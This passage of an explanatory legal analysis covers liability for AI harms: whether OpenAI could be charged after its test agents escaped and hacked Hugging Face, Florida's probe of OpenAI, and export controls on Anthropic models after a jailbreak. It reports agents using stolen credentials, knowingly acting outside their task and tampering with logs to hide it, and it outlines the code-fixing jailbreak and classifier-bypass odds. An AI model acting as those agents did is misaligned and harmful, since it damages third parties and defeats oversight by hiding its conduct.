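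Victims who are not customers have uneven protection. US product law generally lets injured bystanders sue, so the hospital patient could sue without having a subscription. But the people whose pictures others altered with Grok often had no dealings with the chatbot and suffered no bodily injury, and states have brought their own suits over those images. Hugging Face, in a similar position, could sue OpenAI for negligence, but US courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses. California's Supreme Court did so in 2019, when businesses near a huge gas leak sued over lost income. Hugging Face would probably have to show that the theft of its code and the damage to its systems were more than financial losses.

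## Pursuing a harm as a crime

A criminal case doesn't require a sale or a customer, so it can cover conduct that product law leaves out, and the victim doesn't have to pay for it. Above the Law reported in July that Hugging Face contacted law enforcement when it first detected its intruder. But a prosecutor has to name a defendant and prove what a person knew or intended, and in the Hugging Face case, only the AI agents seem to have intended the break-in.

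### Whom a prosecutor can charge

The user is usually the easiest person to prosecute. In the hypothetical hospital case, the subscriber meant to break in and knew that the hospital had not agreed. Whether a chatbot or a friend wrote the code does not affect the subscriber's guilt. Some of Grok's users are in a similar position. Since May 2025, the federal Take It Down Act has generally made it a crime to knowingly publish a sexual deepfake of a real person without consent. A prosecutor can charge whoever posted the image without deciding whether the chatbot should have made it.

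The operator is whoever runs the system when it does harm. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury later indicted the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. Federal investigators had criticised both Uber's safety culture and the driver's inattention, but the driver's lapse was much easier to turn into a charge. AI agents often have no equivalent of the safety driver. METR's president, Chris Painter, told the Senate hearing on 30 September that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in its July test (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

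Executives are normally guilty only of crimes they personally committed, ordered or knowingly helped with. Food and drug law is an exception. In United States v. Park (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the problem and had not done so. Hacking law has no such rule, so an executive is not guilty merely for running a company whose AI agents broke into a computer system.

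The remaining possible defendant is the company that developed the AI. Prosecutors do pursue companies, and French prosecutors have investigated X, but they have to find the mental element of the crime, such as intent, somewhere within the company.

### How a company acquires a guilty mind

US federal law attributes an employee's state of mind to the company when the employee commits a crime on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court approved this in New York Central Railroad v. United States (1909), a case about illegal rebates that railway managers had given a sugar company. The employee can be junior, and a written policy against the conduct is no defence. English law has traditionally been narrower and required the state of mind to be that of someone senior enough to count as the company's directing mind.

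Knowledge can also be spread among several people. In United States v. Bank of New England (1987), a federal appeals court allowed jurors to combine what different employees knew when deciding whether the bank had known of its duty to report large cash withdrawals. At OpenAI, one person may have known that the classifiers were off and another that agents had taken over an internal server. Together, those facts make the danger much clearer. But judges have been reluctant to establish intent this way, since combining what employees knew about a risk does not show that any of them wanted the harm.

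These rules do not fit an AI agent's acts, despite the name. In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, and the rule for companies attributes both that person's act and their state of mind to the company. An AI agent can perform the act, but no court has recognised it as having the kind of mind a crime requires. Ahmed Ghappour, a lawyer who has litigated hacking cases for many years, told TechCrunch that this makes an AI agent unlike an employee.

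The law has long covered crimes committed through a blameless intermediary, such as a child sent to steal. Federal law punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if that person did it directly. An engineer who told agents to break into Hugging Face would be guilty on this basis. But nobody at OpenAI is known to have done so, and the law requires a person to have acted wilfully. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told the Associated Press that an agent's intention would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies" (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*).

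### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Critics have complained for decades that the CFAA is too broad, but it is too narrow for break-ins by AI agents because it assumes that a human intended them, as Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*. The table lists the act's main hacking offences, with the prison terms for a first offence.

| Provision | State of mind | Result | Maximum term | The hospital's attacker | OpenAI |
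|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1030(a)(2) | Intends to access a computer without authorization | Obtains information | 1 year, or 5 in aggravated cases | Guilty | Agents took data, but no person is known to have intended the access |
| 1030(a)(4) | Knowingly accesses it, intending to defraud | Obtains something of value | 5 years | Guilty only if the theft was part of a fraud | No known intent to defraud |
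| 1030(a)(5)(A) | Knowingly sends code or a command, intending damage | Damage | 10 years, or more if someone is badly hurt | Guilty | No known intent to damage |
| 1030(a)(5)(B) | Intends the access and is reckless about damage | Damage | 5 years | Guilty | Possibly reckless, but without intended access |
| 1030(a)(5)(C) | Intends the access | Damage and loss | 1 year | Guilty | No known intended access |

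Most of the other elements are present in the July break-in. Nearly any computer connected to the internet is a "protected computer" under the act. The agents used stolen credentials, so they lacked authorization. "Damage" means impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system. Copying four code repositories may not qualify by itself, but the agents also ran unauthorized code inside the company's systems, forcing it to rebuild some of them, and that probably does qualify. "Loss" includes the cost of investigation and repair, and losses of $5,000 are enough to make a violation of (a)(5)(B) a felony.

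Section 1030(a)(5)(B) has attracted the most attention because it contains the word "recklessly". *AI Gone Rogue*, by the Ballard Spahr lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), argues that running a highly capable model on hacking tasks, with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside, could be reckless disregard of a known risk. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor quoted by Tucker, says the Justice Department has statutes it can use against a company that tested its agents recklessly.

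A developer that carelessly lets its AI agents escape its control may well be reckless about whether they access other computers without authorisation, but the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) has no offence of reckless access. Section (a)(5)(B) applies to a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result. It covers a hacker who breaks into a hospital's computers to read records and crashes the scheduling system by mistake. British law has a similar gap, because the Computer Misuse Act 1990 punishes reckless impairment of a computer only if the person knows that the act is unauthorised.

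Legislatures can make it a crime to contain something dangerous carelessly. Tucker reports that Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared the AI companies to the owner of a tiger in an unlocked cage. California lawmakers wrote a specific criminal statute for roughly that situation. A person who keeps an animal they know to be dangerous without ordinary care commits a felony if it kills someone.

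### United States v. Morris

The case people cite most often against OpenAI is the conviction of Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student who released a self-copying program, or worm, on 2 November 1988. It got into other people's computers by exploiting flaws in common software and by guessing passwords. Morris wanted it to spread unnoticed, so he had it check whether each computer already had a copy. Administrators might have blocked the worm by making their machines always report a copy, so Morris had it copy itself anyway one time in seven. This was far too often, and thousands of machines slowed down or crashed. Repairs cost between $200 and more than $53,000 at each site.

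At the time, the CFAA punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorization and thereby stopped others from using them, causing a loss of at least $1,000. Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended to cause that harm. In 1991 a federal appeals court disagreed and held that "intentionally" applied only to the access. Morris received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine. Congress later rewrote the damage offences and graded them by state of mind, but (a)(5)(C) still works much as the old provision did.

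Cohen and colleagues cite Morris in support of charging an AI company, because the worm spread without further direction from its creator. But the case was decided on whether Morris intended the access, and he wrote the program to enter other people's computers. Only the extent of the damage was accidental. OpenAI meant its agents to attack targets inside a sealed test, so their access to Hugging Face was accidental. The same lawyers also cite Bowen v. Porsche (2021), a civil case in which a judge let a CFAA claim proceed over a harmful software update to cars, but there too the access was intended, because Porsche meant to send the update.

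In Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), Mike Masnick says the recent break-ins did little damage compared with the worm. That might persuade a prosecutor not to bring charges, but it would be no defence under (a)(2), which only requires that the intruder obtain information.

### The arguments for and against a charge

Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told senators that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident, they "would read like a criminal indictment" and include a confession (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). This is a fair description of the agents' conduct, since they used stolen credentials and noted that the attack was outside their task. Painter testified that they also spent days trying to hide their cheating, partly by interfering with logs. Jurors usually treat such concealment by a person as a sign of guilt.

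But substituting an employee adds a state of mind that the law can attribute to the company, without any evidence that a person had it. The law does convict companies, which have no minds either, but it does so by first finding a guilty human, and judges are supposed to resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Ohm's comparison is therefore a better argument for changing the law than for an indictment under it. He seems to accept the difficulty, as Liu reports that he described autonomous systems as a hard case for criminal statutes that depend on human intent.

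Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit of the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". The department's rules support his view because they require prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. According to the published evidence, OpenAI's staff did not connect the break-in to their test until a week after it was over.

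Bailey's conclusion might change if a message surfaced showing that an engineer saw agents inside Hugging Face on 12 July and left them running. Access after that moment might be intentional, and the engineer's state of mind could be attributed to the company. No such message is public. The advice on 27 June to let the test continue concerned agents misusing OpenAI's own server. Senator Josh Hawley has called it reckless that testing continued after OpenAI had detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). He may be right, but a prosecutor who proved recklessness would still have to prove that the access was intended.

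The argument from repetition is better. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company could say it didn't know its models might do this, and that after several incidents, another incident is at least "knowing". In criminal law, however, knowingly causing a result usually means being aware that it is practically certain, and being aware only that it might happen is closer to recklessness.

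Large numbers of agents narrow that difference considerably. Suppose each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of entering an outside system, and a company launches 10,000 of them. If the agents act independently, the chance that at least one gets into somebody else's computer is:

1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 99.995 per cent

A company that knew this rate would be practically certain that some agent would break in, even though any particular agent almost surely would not. The rate here is invented, and the agents in July were far from independent. They coordinated on a message board, which makes it more likely that either many agents break in or none do. The prosecutor would also need to prove that somebody at the company knew the rate, and we can't calculate a rate from OpenAI's alleged 80 losses of control without the number of runs. Even with that proof, judges might not accept that a company certain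 of some break-in intended to access a particular victim's computer.

Kajunju's argument has two weaknesses. The incidents came from materially different circumstances and control failures, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out, so OpenAI could not have learned from a misconfigured test at Anthropic that its own isolation would fail. The argument also depends on when the tests were run rather than when they were announced, and several break-ins that became public in August and September may have happened before any company had a reason to look. The argument is weak for July but gets stronger with each test that a company runs now.

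The programmer mortoray (2026), in *Why aren't AI companies being charged for hacking?*, goes further and argues that the companies did intend to hack. In mortoray's view, the break-ins were a foreseeable result of deliberate design choices, and intent transfers when somebody sets out to hack one system and ends up in another. The law does transfer intent in this way, as when a killer shoots at one person and hits another, but only if the original intention was criminal. OpenAI had every right to attack its own test targets, so its original intention was lawful.

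A prosecutor can decline to bring even a plausible case. Since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy, which Bailey helped to develop, of not charging people for good-faith security research, and a developer would surely cite it. Techdirt quotes TechCrunch's suggestion that the department might have been keener to prosecute if the agents had attacked critical infrastructure or belonged to a Chinese company. The second possibility is uncomfortable because the developer's nationality is not an element of any CFAA offence.

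### Who "accesses" a computer through an agent

Perplexity's browser assistant shops on Amazon for its users, and Amazon wanted to keep it out. On 4 August, a federal appeals court ruled in Amazon v. Perplexity that the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to succeed under either the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) or California's equivalent, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

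This decision gives some protection to companies that sell agents to the public. It helps OpenAI much less in the July incident, because OpenAI was running the agents itself and so was both developer and user. The judges also said little about agents that act alone. According to the passage quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), Perplexity's assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and relies on the user's direction. In the July incident, nobody directed the agents to Hugging Face. The question was new and the judges answered it on the facts presented, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), so another court could treat an independent agent differently.

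The decision has the opposite effect for users. If the user is the one who accesses the site, the user is also the one a prosecutor can charge. Someone who tells an agent to get a competitor's price list by any means might have to explain what "any means" included.

### Section 4 of Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, about a month before the break-in, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on AI and security. Most of it concerns defence, such as hardening federal systems. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise three criminal statutes against people who use AI to break into or damage computers, or who use it during a break-in to further another crime. The statutes are the CFAA and the laws against identity-document fraud and wire fraud. The section expressly includes "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data" that someone later uses for a criminal or unlawful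 purpose.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that companies testing agents with reduced safeguards may now face legal exposure that did not exist a few months ago. The risk of an investigation may have risen, but the law has not changed, because a president cannot create a crime by telling prosecutors what to work on. The section, headed "Protection Against Criminal Actors", was evidently written with criminals in mind. It applies to access that is already illegal, so it does not supply the missing mental element.

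Prosecutors had brought no charges over the agents' break-ins by 13 October, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*. In September the FBI had not announced an investigation, and its director, Kash Patel, told a congressional hearing that the bureau should go after people who create such models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". Attorney General Todd Blanche said that the department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law, Tucker reports. Patel's standard would exclude OpenAI on the known facts. However, federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring a CFAA charge, so they could still bring one until July 2031.

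The order's effect on ordinary hackers who use AI is harder to measure, because prosecutors don't have to state in a hacking indictment which priority led them to bring it.

### Using criminal law in a civil case

On 29 September a New York nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), filed a civil suit against OpenAI in San Francisco over the break-in. The suit alleges a crime under Section 502 of California's Penal Code, the state's anti-hacking law. Section 502 lets a computer's owner sue over a violation, but LASST owned none of the computers involved. It therefore relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff treat a breach of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice. According to *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face* (Constantin, 2026), LASST claims standing because it diverted staff and money to respond to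 the hack. It seeks an order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without authorisation, but no damages.

This route has advantages for LASST, which needs to show only that its account is more likely true than not and does not need the victim's help. The victim, Hugging Face, is not a party, and its chief executive, Clement Delangue, told CNN that he did not want to sue OpenAI, although he wanted the law to hold companies responsible. Section 502 is also wider than the CFAA in that it covers a person who knowingly and without permission "causes to be accessed" any computer, so LASST does not have to prove that OpenAI itself accessed the computer.

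LASST still has to show that OpenAI acted "knowingly". For this it cites section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, the part of AB 316 that bars defendants from using the AI's autonomy as a defense. The section applies to a system's developer and to companies that modified or used it. LASST argues in the complaint that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents".

The two sides will probably disagree about what the section removes. OpenAI can say that it is not blaming the agents, only denying that anyone at the company knew. LASST can answer that this is the forbidden defence in different words, since nobody knew only because the agents acted by themselves. OpenAI seems to have the better reading, because the section bars a defence, and LASST must prove knowledge before OpenAI needs one. But that reading would give the section very little effect in cases that depend on a mental element,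 and LASST can fairly argue that the legislature wanted more. The section would probably not apply in a prosecution, because its text refers to harm to a plaintiff.

The Perplexity decision is another obstacle because the federal judges also interpreted section 502, but California's courts do not have to follow a federal court's reading of state law.

An OpenAI spokesperson called the suit "completely without merit" but accepted that the incident was serious. CNBC reported that it appeared to be the first public case seeking to hold a developer liable for harm from its own rogue systems. If LASST won, the court's order would mostly forbid what the law already forbids, but a judge could punish a wilful breach of it as contempt. Proving wilfulness would again depend on what OpenAI's staff knew, though they would find it much harder to claim surprise after a court had warned them.

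Section 1030(g) of the CFAA lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation bring a civil claim. Hugging Face could bring one, but it would still have to prove a violation, including that the access was intentional, so the main benefit over a prosecution is the lower standard of proof.

### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

Florida is trying a different theory, that a human committed the crime and the company helped. A gunman killed two people at Florida State University on 17 April 2025. The state opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI a year later, after prosecutors reviewed chat logs between ChatGPT and Phoenix Ikner, whom they identify as the gunman. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes Uthmeier as saying that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder".

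The theory rests on Florida's accomplice law, under which anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as guilty as the person who commits or attempts it. The release doesn't mention intent. Florida's standard jury instructions require that an accomplice consciously intended the crime to happen and did or said something to bring it about. ChatGPT may have given the gunman useful answers, but to convict OpenAI, the state would have to show that someone there intended a shooting, and it is hard to imagine that anyone did.

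The subpoenas suggest that prosecutors are looking for a person at OpenAI who knew something. They ask for the company's policies and training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users' threats to harm themselves or others, and on cooperation with police. They also ask for lists of the people who worked on ChatGPT and for organisation charts on three dates, the last being the day of the shooting. If a reviewer had read Ikner's messages and ignored them, the state would have a much better case for negligence, but still a poor one for murder.

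OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible. It says the chatbot gave factual answers that were widely available online and did not encourage violence, and that the company gave police information about the account after learning of the shooting. The Supreme Court's decision in Twitter v. Taamneh (2023) would help OpenAI. The families of people killed by terrorists had sued social media companies for aiding the attackers, and the Court unanimously held that the companies were not liable merely for offering a service to everyone and failing to stop some users from abusing it. Taamneh was a civil case about posts written by users, however, and Florida could distinguish it because ChatGPT composes its answers for one user at a time. An answer about how to carry out an attack looks more like counselling a crime than hosting someone else's post does.

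OpenAI could also raise Section 230 as a defense against Florida, because the statute's exception for criminal law covers only federal crimes. A weakness of this defense is that Section 230 protects companies from liability for content provided by others, while the chatbot generates its own words.

No charge against OpenAI has been announced, and Florida has put more visible effort into other approaches. The Florida Attorney General's Office filed a civil complaint on 1 June under the state's consumer-protection statute and common law. In September, Attorney General Uthmeier said he would push for new criminal penalties for companies whose AI aids or abets crimes (News Service of Florida, *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes*, 2026). Later that month he made a further filing in the civil case to stop OpenAI's development work (Rohrer, *AG Uthmeier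 seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, 2026). OpenAI's lawyers would cite his call for new penalties as an admission that existing criminal law doesn't fit, although a state can seek a new crime without conceding that.

### What a criminal investigation does to disclosure

A criminal investigation gives prosecutors the strongest tools for getting evidence, but it also gives the people involved the most reason not to talk. The Fifth Amendment lets individuals refuse to incriminate themselves. Companies have no such right, and in Braswell v. United States (1988) the Supreme Court held that an employee who keeps a company's records must hand them over even if they incriminate the employee. So a grand jury could obtain every transcript and staff message from OpenAI's test, but the engineers who wrote the messages could decline to explain them unless prosecutors gave them immunity.

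The threat of prosecution would probably hamper voluntary inquiries most. Wijk and colleagues needed OpenAI's cooperation to spend six days on its premises. Defence lawyers would tell staff not to talk to outside researchers, because prosecutors could use whatever the staff said. The industry would then learn less about why the agents attacked, even if prosecutors learned more.

Prosecutors and jurors must keep federal grand jury proceedings secret, although witnesses may usually talk about their own testimony. Secrecy protects people who are never charged. It also means that the lack of any announcement about OpenAI is weak evidence that nobody is investigating. Prosecutors seldom publish what they found if they decide not to bring charges, but they can be more open after a conviction. When the utility PG&E pleaded guilty in 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a California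 wildfire, the local district attorney released a long public summary of the investigation.

### What it does to safeguards

PG&E's guilty plea also shows that a company can be guilty of a serious crime without intending harm, if it was careless enough and people died as a result. If a developer's AI agents shut down a hospital and patients died, the developer could conceivably face a manslaughter charge, even in a state where a hacking charge would fail.

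Fear of prosecution ought to make companies more careful, but the fines are unlikely to. A federal court can generally fine a company up to $500,000 for each felony, or twice the gain or loss from the crime, whichever is greater. That is small for a leading AI developer unless the loss is enormous. Executives may worry more about their own liability and about losing government contracts.

Probation is a more direct way to change safeguards. A judge can put a convicted company on probation for up to five years and require a compliance programme, outside monitoring and specific precautions. For an AI developer, these might include isolating tests and pausing a run whenever a monitoring tool raises an alert. But PG&E was already on federal probation, for safety offences connected with a fatal gas explosion, when its equipment started the 2018 fire. The judge, William Alsup, added conditions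 on clearing trees near power lines, yet still called the company "a continuing menace to California" when its probation ended in 2022. AI containment may be harder for a judge to supervise than tree-clearing.

Criminal law can also discourage companies from looking for problems, because prosecutors might use any alert, risk estimate or incident review as evidence of what a company knew. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document their reasoning before each decision about safeguards, since that record can defeat a charge of recklessness. This is sensible when the analysis supports the decision, but if it identifies a risk of escape and managers go ahead anyway, the record proves that they were aware of the risk. A cautious lawyer might therefore have advised Anthropic against searching its old test runs for break-ins.

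The law partly discourages deliberate ignorance. Under Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), a person who believes a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it counts as knowing it. The Justice Department also treats companies more leniently, often declining to prosecute, if they promptly report their own crimes, cooperate and fix the cause. This policy would reward a search like Anthropic's if it turned up a crime. But a company that has never examined its test records has nothing to report, and prosecutors would have to show that it suspected what was in them.

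## Treating an AI model as a national security threat

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export control as the basis for a letter to Anthropic, and the same day Anthropic switched off two of its models for every customer worldwide. Officials had mostly used export control for physical goods and the know-how behind them. A prosecutor who charged OpenAI would have to prove what somebody at the company knew, but the Commerce Department did not have to prove this about Anthropic.

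### How export control works

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes a list of controlled goods, software and technology. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. The State, Defense and Energy departments also review licence applications.

The legal meaning of "export" is broad. Reselling a controlled American machine from Germany to Turkey counts as a reexport, and selling it from one Turkish company to another can also need a licence. A deemed export happens without anything leaving the country. If an American chip designer shows controlled blueprints to an Indian engineer in its Texas office, the law treats that as an export to India unless the engineer has a green card. The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not compiled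 software, the form in which most people run programs.

In an "is informed" letter, BIS tells one company that it now needs a licence for a named item, even if the public list doesn't require one. The letter binds the company on receipt. BIS doesn't normally publish these letters, so competitors with similar products may never hear of them.

Anyone who wilfully breaks export rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation. BIS can also impose a civil penalty of roughly $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, without proving that the exporter knew it was doing wrong. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over sales to China's Huawei. Several agencies investigate violations. The US Department of Justice (2026) credits the FBI, Homeland Security Investigations and the export enforcement office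 at BIS in a forfeiture complaint over equipment and data that allegedly went to China's military.

### The ordinary use on chips

In August 2022, the US Commerce Department sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter that stopped sales of the company's two best AI chips to China and Russia. Six weeks later, the department replaced this stopgap with a rule that applied to every chipmaker and set numerical thresholds that companies could check in advance.

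Under the 2023 version of the rule, the main test multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that scores 4,800 or more is controlled. Nvidia's H100 scores about 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, scores about 148 × 16 ≈ 2,400, half the limit. Commerce responded in April 2025 with another letter, which covered the H20 because of its fast memory and connections, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. By August the government was willing to license H20 sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Commerce had therefore used private letters on chips, and bargained over the result, before it tried either on an AI model.

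None of this stopped Chinese companies from renting the chips. A Chinese lab could train a model on Nvidia hardware in a data centre elsewhere in Asia without importing anything. An interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Operators therefore have to know who is renting their machines, and probably who owns the renter.

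The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. That is the worst case, since Commerce may grant some licences and the word "significant" could allow smaller customers to keep their access.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners who use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Government testers helped probe Fable's safeguards before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic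 models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

The letter went from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It required a licence before Anthropic gave either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*, an article in Cyber Security News, identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited:

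- Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 act (in title 50 of the US Code) allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military-intelligence service.

Accounts differ on how much the letter explained. Reuters and Bloomberg News both saw copies. Reuters reported that the letter mentioned the risk of military-intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Both reports can be true, since the letter could name a kind of danger without giving any facts about it. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government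 directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. without specific details of the concern.

The order applied to foreigners, but Anthropic shut off access for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. A US company that built Fable into its software might also pass on requests from foreign staff without Anthropic knowing. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that such indirect use could count as a deemed export. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". If each foreign user counted as one violation, 10,000 foreign users could bring civil penalties of up to $3.75 billion. Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people.

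### The jailbreak behind it

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards. On 12 June Anthropic said that the technique essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had exposed a few minor, known vulnerabilities. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's later account, adds that in one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, a more serious result than the first statement suggested.

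Anthropic mainly argued that Fable had added nothing. It reported that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. A Chinese intelligence officer could therefore have got this particular result from a Chinese product. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, but others with Amazon's report can easily check the claim. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic within two days.

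The government had a case even without that one demonstration. Fable had the same hacking abilities as Mythos, restricted by safeguards, and outsiders had found a way past some of those safeguards within three days of the launch. Officials could reasonably have worried that the next method would get past more of them. If they had waited for proof, a foreign intelligence service might have used that method first. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) also reports that reviewers at the National Security Agency had raised concerns, and those reviewers may have known things that neither Amazon nor Anthropic did.

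Anthropic answered that no developer can promise perfect resistance to jailbreaks. It argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be a reason for "recalling a commercial model", and that applying this standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases. The argument is right about narrow jailbreaks in general, but it is weaker for a company that describes its own model as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled experts, because a broader jailbreak of such a model would do more harm.

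### Whether the law reaches a chatbot

Lutnick's letter depended on two new ideas, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was that an AI model is itself controlled technology, whereas the AI rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025, and that the Trump administration declined to enforce, had covered only a model's weights. The second was that letting someone use a model over the internet is an export. BIS had said the opposite about cloud software in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and the industry still relies on them. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked it.

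The November chip rule largely avoids this problem by licensing the hardware. Somebody exports the chip, even if the customer only uses it through a web connection. A Fable subscriber, by contrast, receives answers while the weights stay on a server.

The statute gives the government some support. Section 4817 allows it to impose interim controls by, for example, informing a person that a licence is required, which is close to what Lutnick did. But the section applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with public comment. The military-intelligence rule is also tied to particular countries, so it is an odd basis for requiring a licence to serve a customer in Canada.

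No judge decided these questions in June. Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, but Legion LegalTech, a US company with staff in Canada that had built its platform on Fable, sued on 23 June. It argued that the order exceeded the 2018 act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. Legion could argue that the dispute isn't over because Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls, but a judge may well prefer to wait until it does.

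### Mythos came back first

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and the two sides talked almost daily. Lutnick wrote again on 26 June. In passages published in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he said that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick did not mention Fable in the letter.

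Commerce cleared Mythos to return first because the government knew who would be using it, even though it had fewer safeguards than the other version. A product regulator would have cleared the other version first, since Mythos was the more dangerous product under any theory of defective design.

The 12 June export controls on both models ended on 30 June. In a post quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick wrote that BIS had evaluated "the diversion risks now presented" by the models and that the controls were withdrawn. Fable returned to customers on 1 July.

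Alongside the withdrawal, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and to report malicious activity. The 30 June letter reserves Commerce's right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by lawyers at Spencer Fane, notes that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and promises no notice, hearing or appeal.

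### What the retesting established

Anthropic also changed the product by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to block Amazon's technique. The company says the classifier succeeds in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

That figure is less reassuring than it sounds if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds would be:

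1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 per cent

In practice, attempts with the same technique aren't independent, and Anthropic monitors accounts for this kind of persistence. It also says the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs. But a block rate is weak evidence of safety without some idea of how many attempts an attacker can make before somebody notices.

Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before the controls ended. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers examined the old and new versions and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had supposedly justified the order, which is awkward for Commerce. The most charitable explanation is that strong safeguards can still be too weak for an unusually capable model.

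The public has only Anthropic's description of CAISI's findings. Days after the president's June order on AI, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. So customers, competitors and foreign governments can't check whether the new classifier made a difference or mainly gave both sides a way to end the dispute.

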